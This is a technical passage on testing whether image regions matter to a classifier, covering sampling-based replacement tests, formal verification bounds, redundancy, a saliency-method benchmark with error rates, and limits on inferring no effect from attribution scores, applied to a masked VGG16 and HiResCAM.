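No finite number of unchanged outputs proves that a region is irrelevant, but it can limit how common the exceptions are. Let $q$ be the share of possible replacements that would change the output. The chance that $n$ random replacements all leave the output unchanged is $(1-q)^n$. With $q = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this chance is just under 5%. After 300 unchanged outputs, we can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of replacements would change the output. This applies only to the image tested and the collection that supplied the replacements. If all 300 came from photographs of animals, the result is little evidence about replacements that contain text or watermarks.

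Bilodeau and colleagues show what repeated evaluation can guarantee under a stronger assumption. They assume that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the input, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz bound. Let a feature vary over a range of width $\delta$, and suppose we want to detect any effect of size $\varepsilon$ or more. If the effect reaches $\varepsilon$ at some point well inside the range, it cannot vanish immediately on either side, so it must be nonzero on a stretch $2\varepsilon/L$ wide. One random value falls in that stretch with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, and at least one of $n$ values does so with probability

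$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

If the feature has no effect, the test never reports one.

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each value has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, and five values together have a 92% chance. But the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels and the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues report that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, which fits a chance of $0.4^{10}$ per evaluation. By the same reasoning, 20 pixels would take about 200 million evaluations, and the dead zone of the masked VGG16 has 12,096 pixels.

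These figures describe the worst case, in which the effect occurs only in one small part of the space of possible contents. If a model does depend on a region, a few replacements often reveal it. The guarantee also needs a reliable value of $L$, which is hard to obtain for a deep network.

### Formal bounds

Formal verification covers all possible contents of the region in one calculation, instead of sampling them. It gives each pixel in the region a range of values, such as 0 to 1, and works out the range of values that each unit can take. This produces a lower and an upper bound on the class score that hold whatever the region contains.

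Suppose the region is one pixel $r$ with values from 0 to 1, the rest of the image contributes $c$, and the class score is $3 + \mathrm{ReLU}(r + c - 2)$. If $c = 0.5$ on a particular image, the input to the ReLU lies between −1.5 and −0.5, so the ReLU outputs zero and the score is 3 whatever the pixel's value. This proves that the pixel is irrelevant on that image, even though it is connected to the score. The proof applies only to images with $c = 0.5$, since with $c = 1.5$ the pixel could raise the score to 3.5. If preprocessing guaranteed that $c$ never exceeded 1, the same calculation would prove that the pixel is irrelevant for every image.

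Bounds can also support weaker claims, which are often enough. If the score for "dog" stays above the score for "wolf" whatever the region contains, the region cannot reverse their order, even if it changes both scores. If the score can vary by at most 0.02, the region is nearly irrelevant on that image.

Simple bounds are usually too wide. Take the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(r) - r$ for $r$ between 0 and 1. It is always zero, but the two terms each range from 0 to 1, so subtracting their ranges gives bounds of −1 and 1. Dividing the range of $r$ into ten parts narrows the bounds to −0.1 and 0.1, but no finer division brings them to zero. In a deep network, the excess accumulates. If each filter's absolute weights add up to 2, the ranges can double in width at each layer, and after the thirteen convolutional layers of VGG16 they could be 8,192 times as wide as at the start.

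More precise methods track formulas instead of ranges. In the last example, $r$ is never negative, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(r)$ equals $r$ and the difference is exactly zero. This works as long as the content of the region cannot switch any ReLU on or off. If it can switch $m$ ReLUs, an exact method may have to consider both states of each, which gives up to $2^m$ combinations, or about a million for 20 ReLUs and about $10^{90}$ for 300. A verification program can rule out many combinations early, but the worst case remains exponential.

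Network size is therefore a severe constraint. VGG16 has more than 13 million ReLUs, and a large region can affect a substantial share of them. Exact bounds are realistic for small networks, or for regions and ranges so small that few ReLUs change state. If the region is half a photograph and can have any content, the bounds for a network like VGG16 are likely to be too wide to prove anything, unless no path connects the region to the output.

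### When two regions contain the same evidence

Redundancy can make a replacement test miss a region that the model uses. For example, let the output be $\max(x_1, x_2)$, with both inputs equal to 1.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with the two wheels of the car, removing either input alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it to 0. The same can happen with a photograph of two similar dogs, because covering one leaves the other as evidence.

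One can reveal the dependence here by removing both inputs together, or by starting with both removed and restoring one, which raises the output from 0 to 1. Setting $x_1$ to 2 instead of 0 also reveals it, because the output rises to 2. The masking methods that Phang and colleagues studied use the first two approaches. One objective is to find a small region whose removal destroys the prediction, and the other is to find a small region that is sufficient for it. Using both objectives gave the best maps.

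Testing every combination is rarely possible. A grid of 14 by 14 cells has 19,110 pairs and $2^{196}$ subsets. It is more practical to test a region on many images, including some where the rest of the image contains little evidence for the class.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, examined how 14 attribution methods handle redundancy and other logical relations. They created 21 small datasets in which AND, OR and XOR gates determine the label. Their XOR gate is true if exactly one input is true. Some inputs did not affect the label and served as a comparison. Because the researchers generated every possible combination of inputs, they knew which inputs were enough to determine each label. If an OR gate is true, a single true input is enough and any others are redundant. If it is false, all its inputs are necessary, because any of them could have made it true.

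They trained small convolutional networks and transformers on these datasets. About three quarters of the networks reached 100% accuracy, and the main results cover only those. A method made an error on a sample if it ranked at least one necessary input below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. The table shows average error rates for some of the methods, with both labels weighted equally.

| Method | Samples with an error |
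|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50% |

No method was fully reliable in any scenario. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had particular trouble with redundant inputs, while many other methods did worse when all inputs were necessary. XOR gates were difficult for every method.

Schwenke and Atzmueller also found that many methods gave irrelevant inputs scores above zero, or scores that varied widely. They therefore compared each score with those of the irrelevant inputs instead of with zero. Some of these nonzero scores may be correct because, as the researchers acknowledge, an input can be irrelevant to the label and still slightly change the network's numerical output. Their networks were small and their inputs were not images, so the error rates may not apply to photographs.

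In a further experiment, researchers masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input, then trained new networks on the remaining inputs. These networks were more accurate than the visible inputs should have allowed, by an average of 22 to 54 percentage points depending on the method, or 4 to 21 points after allowing for informed guessing. The positions of the masked inputs probably revealed the label. For example, if a method masks an input only when it is false, a network can learn that masked inputs are false. The networks could learn such patterns because they were trained on masked data. A network trained without masks may respond to them less predictably.

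### What attribution scores cannot establish

When only attribution scores are available, a zero is not proof that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any method that is both complete and linear, inferring no effect from a score close to zero can be no better than guessing. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

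The result depends on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline has some probability of lying outside the neighbourhood of interest. A black baseline image usually satisfies this assumption. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

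A one-dimensional example shows why the scores provide so little information. With one feature, completeness fixes the feature's score at $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. The example uses $x = 2$, $x' = 0$ and four functions that all equal 1 at $x = 2$.

| Function | Value at the baseline | Attribution | Slope at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\lvert x - 1 \rvert$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
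| $\min(x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An attribution of either 0 or 1 can come from a function that is flat near $x = 2$ or from one that is rising there. The score depends on the function's value at the baseline, which is unrelated to its behaviour near $x = 2$.

The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a feature has an effect near the input. Let the specificity be the probability of correctly reporting no effect, and the sensitivity the probability of correctly reporting one, each for the least favourable model. Then

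$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which is as good as the best possible use of the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the result to groups of features, so it covers image regions.

A trained network may not be the worst case, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on the three image datasets every method was close to guessing. The image results are weak evidence about whole regions, because each feature was a single pixel and a small change to one pixel usually has very little effect.

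The theorem does not affect some zeros. If tracing shows that a region has no path to the output, no model with those connections can respond to it, so the second assumption fails. The connections then prove that the region is irrelevant, and the attribution score is only consistent with that. A zero in the raw gradient also remains informative, because Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably distinguishes sensitive from insensitive models if the changes are small enough, though they do not show how small. HiResCAM's guarantee for networks with one dense layer still holds too, because the class score is linear in the cells and so cannot behave differently at other cell values.

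### Applying the checks to the masked VGG16

The masked VGG16 divides an image into three bands. The table sets out what each check should find in them.

| Pixel rows | HiResCAM value | Pixel gradient (derived) | Effect of new content on the class scores (derived) | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 88 | Positive in places, zero in others | Usually nonzero | Usually a change | The model can use these rows. A zero in the map does not show that it ignores the pixels there. |
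| 89 to 170 | Zero on every image | Usually nonzero near row 89, fading towards row 170 | Usually a change, smaller towards row 170 | The model can use these rows. The zero comes from the way the map is made. |
| 171 to 224 | Zero on every image | Exactly zero on every image | No change at all | The model ignores these rows on every image. |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues reported the HiResCAM zeros. The columns marked as derived are predictions based on the network's connections, not measurements. These predictions are certain only for the bottom band. For the other two bands, one would have to run the network to confirm that the scores change.

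The STACK-MIX images make it easy to check whether the network ignores the bottom band. If preprocessing does not mix the rows, the network must give each joined image exactly the same class scores as the photograph that supplied its top 170 rows. Any difference larger than the variation between repeated runs would mean there is a mistake in the mask or the software.

To test the middle band, one can replace rows 89 to 170 with the same rows from other photographs and compare the class scores as well as the predicted class, because the upper rows may contain enough evidence to keep the prediction the same while the scores change. A single clear change in a score would prove that the model depends on rows that HiResCAM always shows as black.
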